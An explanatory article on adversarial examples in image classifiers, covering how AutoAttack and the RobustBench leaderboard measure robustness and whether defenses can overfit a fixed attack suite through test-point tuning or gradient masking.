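# Fixed attack suites and robustness leaderboards: can defenses overfit them?

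## Adversarial examples and why measuring robustness is hard

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker alters the photograph's colour values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then gives it a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their examples include a set of barely altered photographs, all of which the image classifier AlexNet labelled "ostrich".

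Random noise harms a classifier far less than deliberate changes do. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and the classifier was still right about half the time. Deliberate changes with roughly a sixteenth of that spread reduced its accuracy to zero. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that this happens because small deliberate changes add up, while random ones mostly cancel. If a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the total will raise it by ε times n times the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow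 and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur.

### Threat models and robust accuracy

Any classifier fails if the attacker can change the image without limit. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Evaluations usually assume a "white-box" attacker, who has the model's weights and knows how the defense works. Cryptographers likewise assume that attackers know how a scheme works, since a scheme that relies on keeping its design secret doesn't stay safe for long.

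To limit the attacker's capabilities, researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed. They measure the change with a norm, a rule for turning thousands of differences into one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The same change can be within budget under one norm and over it under the other. For example, moving all 3,072 colour values in an image by 8 steps out of 255 is within an L-infinity budget of 8/255 but exceeds an L2 budget of 0.5 (with colours scaled from 0 to 1). Moving a single value by 100 steps is within that L2 budget but exceeds the L-infinity one.

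Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited", since real attackers need not keep their changes small. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, and that the definition is precise enough for someone to prove a claim wrong.

With the threat model fixed, the score follows. Robust accuracy, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define it, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. For n test images x with correct labels y, a classifier f and a set Δ of allowed changes δ:

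$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for all }\delta\in\Delta\,\big]$$

The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. One bad δ is enough to lose the image.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the truth between them

Robustness is hard to verify because it must hold for all allowed changes to an image. At a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph can take up to 17 settings, so the number of possible images can have more than 3,700 digits. No computer can try them all, and no known shortcut works in general. *Reluplex* (2017) proves that checking even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, meaning that nobody expects an algorithm that is both exact and fast on every case. Approximation can be hard too. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018)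 extends the hardness result, for one norm, to estimating the smallest harmful change within a guaranteed factor.

These are worst-case results, and programs called verifiers settle many individual cases. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call the problem open. In their competition, a verifier may prove that a property holds, produce a counterexample, or run out of time, and the organizers generally do not know the right answer beforehand. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply its counterexample.

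In practice, attacks and certificates each give a partial measurement of robustness. An attack is a search for a harmful δ. Finding one proves that the model is not robust on that image, but if the search fails, the image may be robust or the search may have been poor. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no harmful δ exists for a given image, so the fraction of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound.

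Suppose a test set has ten images.

| Images | Truth within the budget | Weak attack | Stronger attack | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | robust | finds nothing | finds nothing | proof |
| 4 | robust | finds nothing | finds nothing | no answer in time |
| 5 | not robust | finds nothing | finds nothing | no proof possible |
| 6–7 | not robust | finds nothing | succeeds | no proof possible |
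| 8–9 | not robust | succeeds | succeeds | no proof possible |
| 10 | wrong even when unchanged | already lost | already lost | not counted |

The true robust accuracy is 40%. The weak attack leaves seven images correctly classified, for a measured robust accuracy of 70%. The stronger attack gives 50%, and the certificates guarantee at least 30%. The attack gap is measured robust accuracy minus the exact figure on the same images, so it is 30 points for the weak attack and 10 for the stronger one. It can never be negative. The attack results alone don't reveal the gap, because images 4 and 5 look the same in them.

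*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains one of several techniques for producing certificates, which needs only a single run of the model. Some networks have a built-in cap, the Lipschitz constant, on how fast their scores can change as the input changes. If the cap is 1 in the L2 norm and the winning class leads the runner-up by 0.5, no change smaller than 0.5 divided by √2, about 0.35, can change the label.

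Certificates would remove much of the difficulty, but they are mostly unavailable for the best models. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both bounds at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For a network trained to be easy to certify, attacks showed that robust accuracy was at most 36.69% and certificates showed that it was at least 35.84%, a gap of less than one point. A second network with the same architecture, trained only to withstand attacks, had higher accuracy both under attack (41.99%) and on unchanged images (73.55% against 53.69%). But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images they tried, with 1,000 seconds for each. For a network like that, only the attack figure is informative. Croce and colleagues hold that the attack figure is usually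 much closer to the true robust accuracy than the certified figure, which is plausible but depends entirely on how good the attack is.

A certificate also covers only the images it was computed for. It closes the attack gap on a test set but doesn't show how the model performs on new images.

### How an attack searches

The most widely used attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the gradient, which indicates whether to raise or lower each colour value to increase the model's error (its "loss"). In the L-infinity case, PGD works as follows.

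1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2, for tens or thousands of rounds, and perhaps restart from a new random point.

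In symbols, with step size α and projection Π:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big)$$

PGD is a hill-climbing method, so it can stop at a local maximum of the loss and miss a higher one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

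That gave them a way to train robust models as well as to test them. Ordinary training picks the weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training picks the weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

PGD handles the inner maximum by searching for the most damaging change to each training image, and the outer minimum then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered images correctly. The method has held up well. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) measured 47% when they tried to break it and other defenses in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

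PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so training can lower the loss by removing adversarial examples or by making PGD worse at finding them. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that a defense can overfit to the attack used in its training, and that testing it with the same attack is then likely to overstate its robustness.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when gradient-based attacks fail on a model even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. It can happen unintentionally. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a published CIFAR-10 model whose scores were so extreme that the gradient of the usual loss rounded to zero for nearly every colour value, so PGD had no gradient to follow. They divided all the model's scores by a constant, which kept the highest score highest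 and so left the model's decisions and adversarial examples unchanged. PGD then worked, and the measured robust accuracy dropped sharply.

Athalye and colleagues sorted the defenses whose design causes masking into three kinds. Some contain a step with no usable gradient, such as a filter that rounds or cleans the image first. Others add randomness, so each gradient is correct for only one random draw. The third kind runs the image through so many computations in a row that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The researchers also listed symptoms of masking, such as an attack without access to gradients beating one that has it, or an attack allowed to change the image by any amount still failing on some images. Either symptom means the search is broken and the model may well not be robust.

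### Adaptive attacks

The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed for a particular defense by someone who knows how that defense works.

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) is an attack method that handles randomness in the model. The attacker runs the model many times on the same image, computes a gradient each time, and follows the average. A change to the image that raises the loss on average will usually still work when the model runs again with a new random draw.

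Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker get around steps that have no usable gradient. A network computes its answer in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass through the same steps. The attacker replaces the problematic step with a smooth function that behaves similarly, but only in the backward pass. For example, a filter that cleans up an image produces output nearly identical to its input, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing. The gradient is slightly wrong at each iteration of the attack, but it is accurate enough to guide the attack over many iterations.

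Athalye and colleagues used such tools to examine nine defenses presented at a leading 2018 conference as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

After earlier warnings, researchers began testing their own defenses with adaptive attacks, but many still overestimated how robust those defenses were. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen newer defenses, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. The defenders had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defense without asking what would break theirs. No single attack would have sufficed for all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive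 attacks "cannot be automated".

### Why the field wanted a standard test

Tests that researchers ran on their own defenses were unreliable. When Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published models with one fixed procedure, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten points. Attacks by outside experts were better but slow. According to Carlini and colleagues' guidelines, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as attacking them. Published code has since removed much of that rebuilding work, but *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) still describes adaptive attacks as often requiring "significant manual effort and insight for each new defense".

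Results from expert attacks are also hard to compare. Suppose one team lowers defense A's measured robust accuracy from 60% to 45%, while defense B stays at 55% because nobody has tried to lower it. B is not necessarily more robust, because both figures are upper bounds that may exceed the true robust accuracy by different, unknown amounts. An earlier website, RobustML, collected outside attacks on published defenses, but Croce and colleagues found that it received too few to give an up-to-date picture.

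The solution adopted in 2020 was an attack suite, a fixed collection of attacks that anyone can run the same way on every model. AutoAttack became the standard suite, and RobustBench the public leaderboard that uses it. Every defense now faces the same test, which takes modest compute and can be run without an expert. But the test is public, and a designer can run it any number of times before publishing. The question is whether designers can now fit defenses to this fixed test, knowingly or not, and how much this has inflated the published scores.

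## How AutoAttack and RobustBench work

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks, with the same settings, on every model. Croce and Hein designed it to address two common reasons why PGD overestimates robustness: the user has to choose a step size, and the usual loss can stop providing a gradient. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that fix these problems. The other two search in different ways, because Croce and Hein also noticed that most papers relied on PGD alone or on something weaker.

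### Auto-PGD and the step size

The suite starts with Auto-PGD (APGD), which tries to raise the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, so it grows as that probability falls.

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and the best size differs from model to model. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so more iterations add little. APGD starts with large steps to explore and shortens them when progress slows.

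1. Start with a step of 2ε. This is the full width of the allowed range, so one step can carry a colour value from one end of it to the other.
2. Stop to check progress at preset points. In a run of 100 iterations these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check raised the loss. Halve it also if the step stayed the same at the last check and the best loss has not improved since.
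4. After halving, return to the best point found so far and continue from there.

Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous move, which keeps the early, large steps from oscillating. The user chooses only the number of iterations, and AutoAttack fixes that at 100. Croce and Hein call such attacks "parameter-free", meaning that the user has nothing to set, but the attacks still have settings, which anyone designing a defense can read.

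To test the scheme, Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without the carry-over) on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was modest, with APGD leaving a mean robust accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the strongest single version of PGD. Switching to the loss described next made a much bigger difference, lowering APGD's average to 48.53%.

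### The DLR loss

A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. Rescaling all the logits, as the previous section explained, leaves the model's decisions and adversarial examples unchanged. But it does change the probabilities, which the model computes from exponentials of the logits. Write z for logits, p for probabilities and y for the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

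$$\nabla_x\,\text{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is almost certain, p_y is close to 1 and every other p is close to 0, so every term is close to 0. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, these terms can round to exactly 0.

Croce and Hein's replacement is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\text{DLR}=\frac{r-z_y}{s_1-s_3}$$

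Here r is the highest logit among the wrong classes, while s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. The numerator is r minus the correct class's logit, so the loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the image. The denominator measures how spread out the logits are. Multiplying every logit by a thousand scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio doesn't change. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the ratio unchanged, because the constant cancels out.

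Suppose a model with four classes looks at a photograph of a cat, and someone then multiplies its logits by 1,000.

| | Original model | Logits × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for cat, dog, deer, ship | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 4000, 3000, 2000, 0 |
| Decision | cat | cat |
| Probability of cat | 0.657 | 1 after rounding |
| Probability of dog | 0.242 | 0 after rounding |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.42 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy gradient | usable | exactly zero |
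| DLR loss | (3 − 4)/(4 − 2) = −0.5 | −1000/2000 = −0.5 |

In the right-hand column, the true probability of "dog" is around 10⁻⁴³⁴, far below what the usual 32-bit number format can hold. The cross-entropy gradient therefore rounds to zero, and APGD can't use it to choose a direction, although the image is just as easy to attack as before. The DLR loss has the same value and gradient in both columns.

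This happened on the CIFAR-10 model with extreme scores described in the previous section, where APGD left 79.67% of images correctly classified with cross-entropy and 41.16% with a version of DLR. The older CW loss uses the correct class's lead without dividing it. It usually works about as well as DLR, but Croce and Hein found models on which it was up to 21 percentage points worse, and none on which it was more than 5 points better.

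AutoAttack uses DLR in a targeted form, which pushes the image toward one chosen wrong class t:

$$\text{Targeted-DLR}=\frac{z_t-z_y}{s_1-\tfrac12(s_3+s_4)}$$

The denominator had to change because, with the old one, the loss for targeting the third-ranked class would be −1 whatever the logits were. In the example, targeting "deer" would give (2 − 4)/(4 − 2) = −1, and the attack would again have no gradient to follow.

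The targeted attack runs nine times per image, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Untargeted DLR always aims for the wrong class that currently scores highest, so it may never try a class that would have been easier to reach. Croce and Hein compared the two versions on 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger one). The targeted version found more adversarial examples on 35 of them, in one case lowering accuracy by a further 12 points. Nine targets cover every wrong class in CIFAR-10 but only a small fraction of those in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

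### FAB and Square Attack

The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest change that produces an error, whereas APGD looks for the worst change within a given budget. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as if it were flat near the current image, moves toward the closest point on it, and repeats from there with a pull back toward the original. The estimated distance to the boundary sets the length of each move, so no one has to choose a step size. If the smallest change FAB finds is within ε, the image counts as a failure for the model.

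FAB uses the gradients of the logits, so a flat loss does not stop it. AutoAttack runs it against nine target classes too. The original, untargeted version computes gradients for all classes at every iteration, which takes too much computation when there are hundreds of classes.

All three of these attacks fail if the gradients are useless, but Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It picks a random square in the image, pushes the colour values inside it to the edge of the budget, and keeps the change if the model's scores move closer to an error. It makes up to 5,000 tries, with squares that start at 80% of the image and shrink on a fixed schedule. This random search is the weakest of the four attacks on most CIFAR-10 models, but it was usually the strongest on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits.

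### Counting the worst case

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If A is the set of attacks, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \prod_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{attack } a \text{ fails on image } i\,\big]$$

An image counts against the model as soon as one attack succeeds, so later attacks need to run only on the remaining images. This saves time without changing the score. An image that remains after every attack has been through 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 random tries.

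Accuracy under the combined attacks is never higher than under the best single attack, and is sometimes well below it because different attacks succeed on different images. These five CIFAR-10 models from Croce and Hein's tests show how much results can differ between the individual attacks. Figures are the percentage of test images still classified correctly, at a perturbation budget of 8/255 or just under it.

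| Defense | Published figure | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabeled images | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Training with a substitute for cross-entropy | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
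| Jacobian regularization | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The first row is typical of ordinary adversarial training. The gradient attacks give nearly the same results, and of the 10,000 images, FAB and Square Attack together broke at most one that had survived both APGD attacks. FAB and Square Attack matter on the unusual models further down the table. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest values in each layer, so its output jumps where the output of other networks changes smoothly. FAB found no adversarial examples on it, and Square Attack did best.

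Targeted DLR was the most dependable component. On every model, it was within 12 points of the best attack, while APGD with cross-entropy was as much as 89 points behind.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Among the 49 models without a random component, the median drop in robust accuracy was 3.9 points, and eight models lost more than 30. The largest drop was on MNIST, from 64.25% to zero. AutoAttack failed to lower only one published figure, where its result was 0.03 points higher. The original evaluation of that defense used 180 restarts of PGD at 200 iterations each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

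Randomized models require a separate variant of the suite, which averages 20 gradients at each step and leaves out FAB. In all nine tests, robust accuracy under this variant was lower than the published figure, by more than 10 points in seven.

These corrections changed the ranking of defenses, so anyone using the published numbers to choose which ideas to build on would have started with the wrong ones. The two highest published robust accuracies among the CIFAR-10 models compared at 8/255 were 68.7% and 66.9%. AutoAttack lowered them to 36.45% and 26.93%, well below the 44.04% it measured for Mądry and colleagues' much older adversarially trained network.

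This result makes a strong case for a fixed suite, because one procedure, with no adjustment to any model, gave a tighter upper bound than almost every team had managed on its own defense. The sample is imperfect, since several authors did not reply or could not supply a model, and Croce and Hein retrained a few networks themselves. A bigger limitation is that all these defenses existed before AutoAttack, so nobody could have tuned them to it. The result therefore shows that the suite beat the testing habits of 2018 to 2020, but it does not show how well the suite measures defenses whose designers could test against it during development. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as "the minimal test for any new defense".

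### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench, which Croce and Hein helped found, publicly ranks defenses using AutoAttack. CIFAR-10 has one leaderboard for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 and another for L2 changes of up to 0.5. The L-infinity limit is also 8/255 for CIFAR-100, and it is 4/255 for ImageNet. Separate leaderboards cover "common corruptions" such as fog and blur, which involve no attacker.

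Croce and colleagues accept only models that meet three conditions.

- **The gradients are generally not zero.** This excludes models that, for example, round the colour values to a few levels first.
- **The model is deterministic.** The same image must always produce the same output. Otherwise even the definition of robust accuracy changes, because a model can be right on one run and wrong on the next.
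- **The model contains no optimization loop.** It may not solve a fresh optimization problem for each image before answering, since computing gradients through such a loop is very hard or very expensive.

Standard attacks often fail on models that break these rules, whether or not the models are robust. Croce and colleagues excluded such models because they valued a reliable ranking over an open one. They acknowledged that the restrictions could bias the leaderboard and promised to lift them if a reliable standard test for the excluded models appeared.

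A new entry also needs a public paper, and the maintainers need the trained weights to run the evaluation themselves. The weights may stay private. Authors who have not yet supplied them can get a temporary listing marked "unverified", which the maintainers may later remove.

Designers score their own defenses before submitting them. The project's instructions, also by Croce and colleagues, show how to do this with a single function call that downloads the CIFAR-10 test images, runs AutoAttack and returns the robust accuracy. This makes results easy to reproduce, but it also means that designers test on the same images used for the official score.

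Most of the ranked models are in the "model zoo", a public collection that anyone can load with two lines of code. It is partly meant to help people who build attacks. Researchers had been testing new attacks on the same two well-known defenses, and Croce and colleagues worried that some attacks might already be overfitting to those. The zoo's dozens of models make a better testbed, and outsiders can use them to check a ranked defense without rebuilding it.

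### Safeguards against tuning

From the beginning, Croce and colleagues wanted to prevent what their abstract calls "overadaptation of new defenses to AutoAttack". Their main safeguard is to invite outside evaluations, especially with adaptive attacks. Each leaderboard entry lists the model's AutoAttack score and its best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that any attack has established. The ranking uses best-known robust accuracy, so one model is in second place despite having a higher AutoAttack score than the leader.

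An outside evaluation can change a model's score very little. In the CIFAR-100 table, RobustBench credits an attack called MALT with lowering the top entry's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image.

The other safeguard is an automatic warning. AutoAttack prints it when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points (20 images out of 10,000) beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved, which is one of the symptoms of gradient masking described earlier. The k-winners-take-all network prompted this rule. Square Attack had lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points after the other attacks finished, so Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again with 30 random starts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

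The warning appears only when Square Attack succeeds where the gradient attacks fail, so a model that defeats all four attacks does not trigger it. The designer also sees the warning first and can keep adjusting the model until the warning disappears. RobustBench lists the warning status of 31 of the 98 defenses in its CIFAR-10 L-infinity table as "Unknown", though most of these are older models in the lower half.

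Outside evaluation depends on volunteers, as it did at RobustML. For most of the 98 defenses, the "best known" figure is the AutoAttack score. It is lower for 16 of them, and in 12 of those cases the lower figure came from the original authors' evaluation. The table doesn't record outside attacks that fail to lower a score, so there may have been more attempts than these counts suggest.

### The leaderboard in 2026

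The top entry in an April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 L-infinity table is a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, published in 2024, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unchanged images. Its training used 300 million synthetic images. The best model in the 2020 re-evaluation, with 59.53% robust accuracy, ranks 36th.

That is real progress over four years, but it has since stalled. None of the 98 defenses has a listed publication date after 2024. In July, *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, also counted 98 models in this table, along with 20 for CIFAR-10 under L2, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet.

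The project is still maintained, but with little activity. In data collected in August and September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, listed the last code change as 31 March 2025 and the latest packaged release as 11 April 2025. It counted seven issues and two merged code contributions in Croce and colleagues' repository over a year, with issues taking about two months to close. The latest item under "News" in the project's instructions is from May 2022. It is hard to tell from outside whether the gap since 2024 reflects slow upkeep or a shortage of submissions.

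Researchers still treat both tools as the standard. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares forms of adversarial training that need less compute, calls RobustBench the most widely adopted framework of its kind. It adds that the entries differ so much in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic data that the ranking is weak evidence of which training method is best. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool for measuring robustness.

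Croce and colleagues promised to switch to a better attack if one consistently beat AutoAttack on many models with similar compute and no tuning. In the April copy, AutoAttack is still the default, so the leaderboard's main test is the one Croce and Hein published in 2020. Defense designers have had six years to become familiar with it.

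## Overfitting to test points and overfitting to an attack

Tuning a defense against RobustBench's public test can inflate its score in two ways. The defense may work better on the 10,000 test images than on other images, or it may be tuned to the four attacks, so that they miss adversarial examples a different attack would find. Researchers call both "overfitting", but they need different remedies. The usual check for the first is to collect new test images, which can miss the second entirely.

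### Splitting the error

Write S for the test set, D for the distribution of images that S came from, and A for the attack. M_A(S) is the measured robust accuracy, R(S) is the exact robust accuracy on the same images, and R(D) is the exact robust accuracy over the whole distribution, which is what a reader of the leaderboard wants to know. Then

$$\underbrace{M_A(S)-R(D)}_{\text{total error}}=\underbrace{M_A(S)-R(S)}_{\text{attack gap}}+\underbrace{R(S)-R(D)}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

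The equation always holds because it only subtracts R(S) and adds it back. Suppose a model scores 70%, but its exact robust accuracy is 64% on the test images and 61% on the distribution. The score is nine points too high, with six points from the attack gap and three from sampling error.

The sampling error and the attack gap both exist without any tuning. Even a model finished before anyone looked at the test images has a sampling error, because 10,000 images never represent all images perfectly, but that error is zero on average. Choosing among models by their scores on S favors those that happen to do well on those particular images, which pushes the chosen model's sampling error upward. This increase is test-point overfitting. Attack overfitting is the part of the attack gap that arises because someone chose or tuned models to make A fail.

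Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured attack gaps exactly on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each unit in these networks passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Tjeng and colleagues rewrote each network as a set of linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for every unit whose input could be positive or negative, and gave the constraints to a solver. For some networks, the solver either found an adversarial example or proved that none existed for every test image. The table covers four such networks with the same architecture, each trained for a different L-infinity budget (with brightness scaled from 0 to 1).

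| Budget | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Attack gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 points |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 points |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 points |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 points |

These networks were trained to minimize a provable bound on the worst-case loss, without using PGD, so tuning to PGD is unlikely to explain the gaps. The gaps arose because PGD did not search well enough. It was far more likely to fail on an image whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the budget.

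An attack gap is therefore not evidence of overfitting, but a designer can raise a score by widening the gap as well as by making the model more robust. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues made this point in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). They treated each attack as defining a surrogate for the true worst-case loss, and called the difference between the two the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A model can improve on the surrogate without improving on the true loss. One denoising defense for ImageNet scored 75% in the evaluation they started from and 0% under their own attack. Since robust accuracy can't go below zero, the gap was exactly 75 points.

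### How the two errors differ

| | Attack gap | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | zero or positive | either, though reuse pushes it up |
| Effect of more test images | none on average | shrinks |
| What exposes it | a better attack on the same images | new images from the same distribution |
| Use to an attacker | adversarial examples that the test missed | no new method of attack |

Averaging over more images doesn't remove the attack gap, because the gap is never negative. Uesato and colleagues note that in ordinary testing, the average loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, whereas the loss under a particular attack is biased toward making the model look safe.

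More random testing of each image would not help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it needs to find it only once.

The last row of the table matters most to anyone who deploys a model. If test-point overfitting inflated the model's score, the model is less robust than advertised, but a company would discover this by running AutoAttack on its own photographs. If the score has a large attack gap, the same check would still give a high score, and an attacker can look for another method that works on the images AutoAttack missed.

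### A model that defeats all four attacks

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gives no useful guidance to any attack in AutoAttack. Its gradients lead FAB and both versions of APGD in unhelpful directions. Its scores hardly change when Square Attack alters a patch of the image, so random search makes no progress. AutoAttack measures 70% robust accuracy, but the exact figure is 40% because many more images have adversarial examples within the budget than the attacks find.

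Someone suspects that the designer overfitted the benchmark, collects another 10,000 photographs from the same source, and runs AutoAttack on them. The result is again about 70%. The masking comes from how the network computes its scores, so it also hinders AutoAttack on photographs that the designer never saw. Testing on a million new photographs would reduce the sampling error, but the result would still overstate the network's robustness.

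The algebra shows why. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, and split the difference between the old and new scores into three parts. One part was the effect of adapting models to the old images, another was any difference between the old and new distributions, and the last was chance in drawing the new images. Their subject was ordinary accuracy, which needs no attack. For robust accuracy there is one more part. Write S′ for the new test set, D′ for its distribution, and g for the attack gap:

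$$M_A(S)-M_A(S')=[g(S)-g(S')]+[R(S)-R(D)]+[R(D)-R(D')]+[R(D')-R(S')]$$

In the thought experiment, the attack gap is about 30 points on both sets, so the first bracket is close to zero. Comparing old and new images subtracts one attack gap from the other, leaving only effects of the images. Replication with new images can therefore reveal test-point overfitting, but it can't rule out attack overfitting. The third bracket is a separate problem, because new images are rarely drawn exactly as the old ones were, and a lower score on them may only mean that they are harder.

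High accuracy under AutoAttack's four attacks does not guarantee robustness. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, report a randomized CIFAR-10 ensemble with about 91% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18% under an adaptive attack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) expresses the common view that gradient masking is unlikely to inflate AutoAttack results, because the suite combines varied attacks, one of which needs no gradients. That is a reasonable expectation for a model that nobody built to resist those attacks.

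### Testing images and attacks separately

An experiment can separate the two kinds of overfitting by varying both the images and the attack. It tests each model on old and new images, under both the old and new attacks, which gives four measurements per model. The new attack should include the old one, so that a model fails on an image if either attack succeeds. Otherwise, the score could rise because the new attack misses images that the old one broke.

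The experiment also needs a reference model that nobody tuned on the old images or against the old attack, to show how much harder the new images are and how much stronger the new attack is in general. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Old images, old attack | New images, old attack | Old images, new attack | New images, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 57% | 59% | 56% |
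| Tuned to the test images | 70% | 61% | 69% | 60% |
| Masks gradients | 70% | 67% | 45% | 42% |

The reference model loses three points on the new images, which suggests that they are harder, and one point under the new attack. The model tuned to the test images loses nine points on the new images, six more than the reference, but the same one point under the new attack. The gradient-masking model loses the same three points as the reference on the new images, but 25 under the new attack. Judged by the first two columns alone, it would look like the best and most trustworthy of the three.

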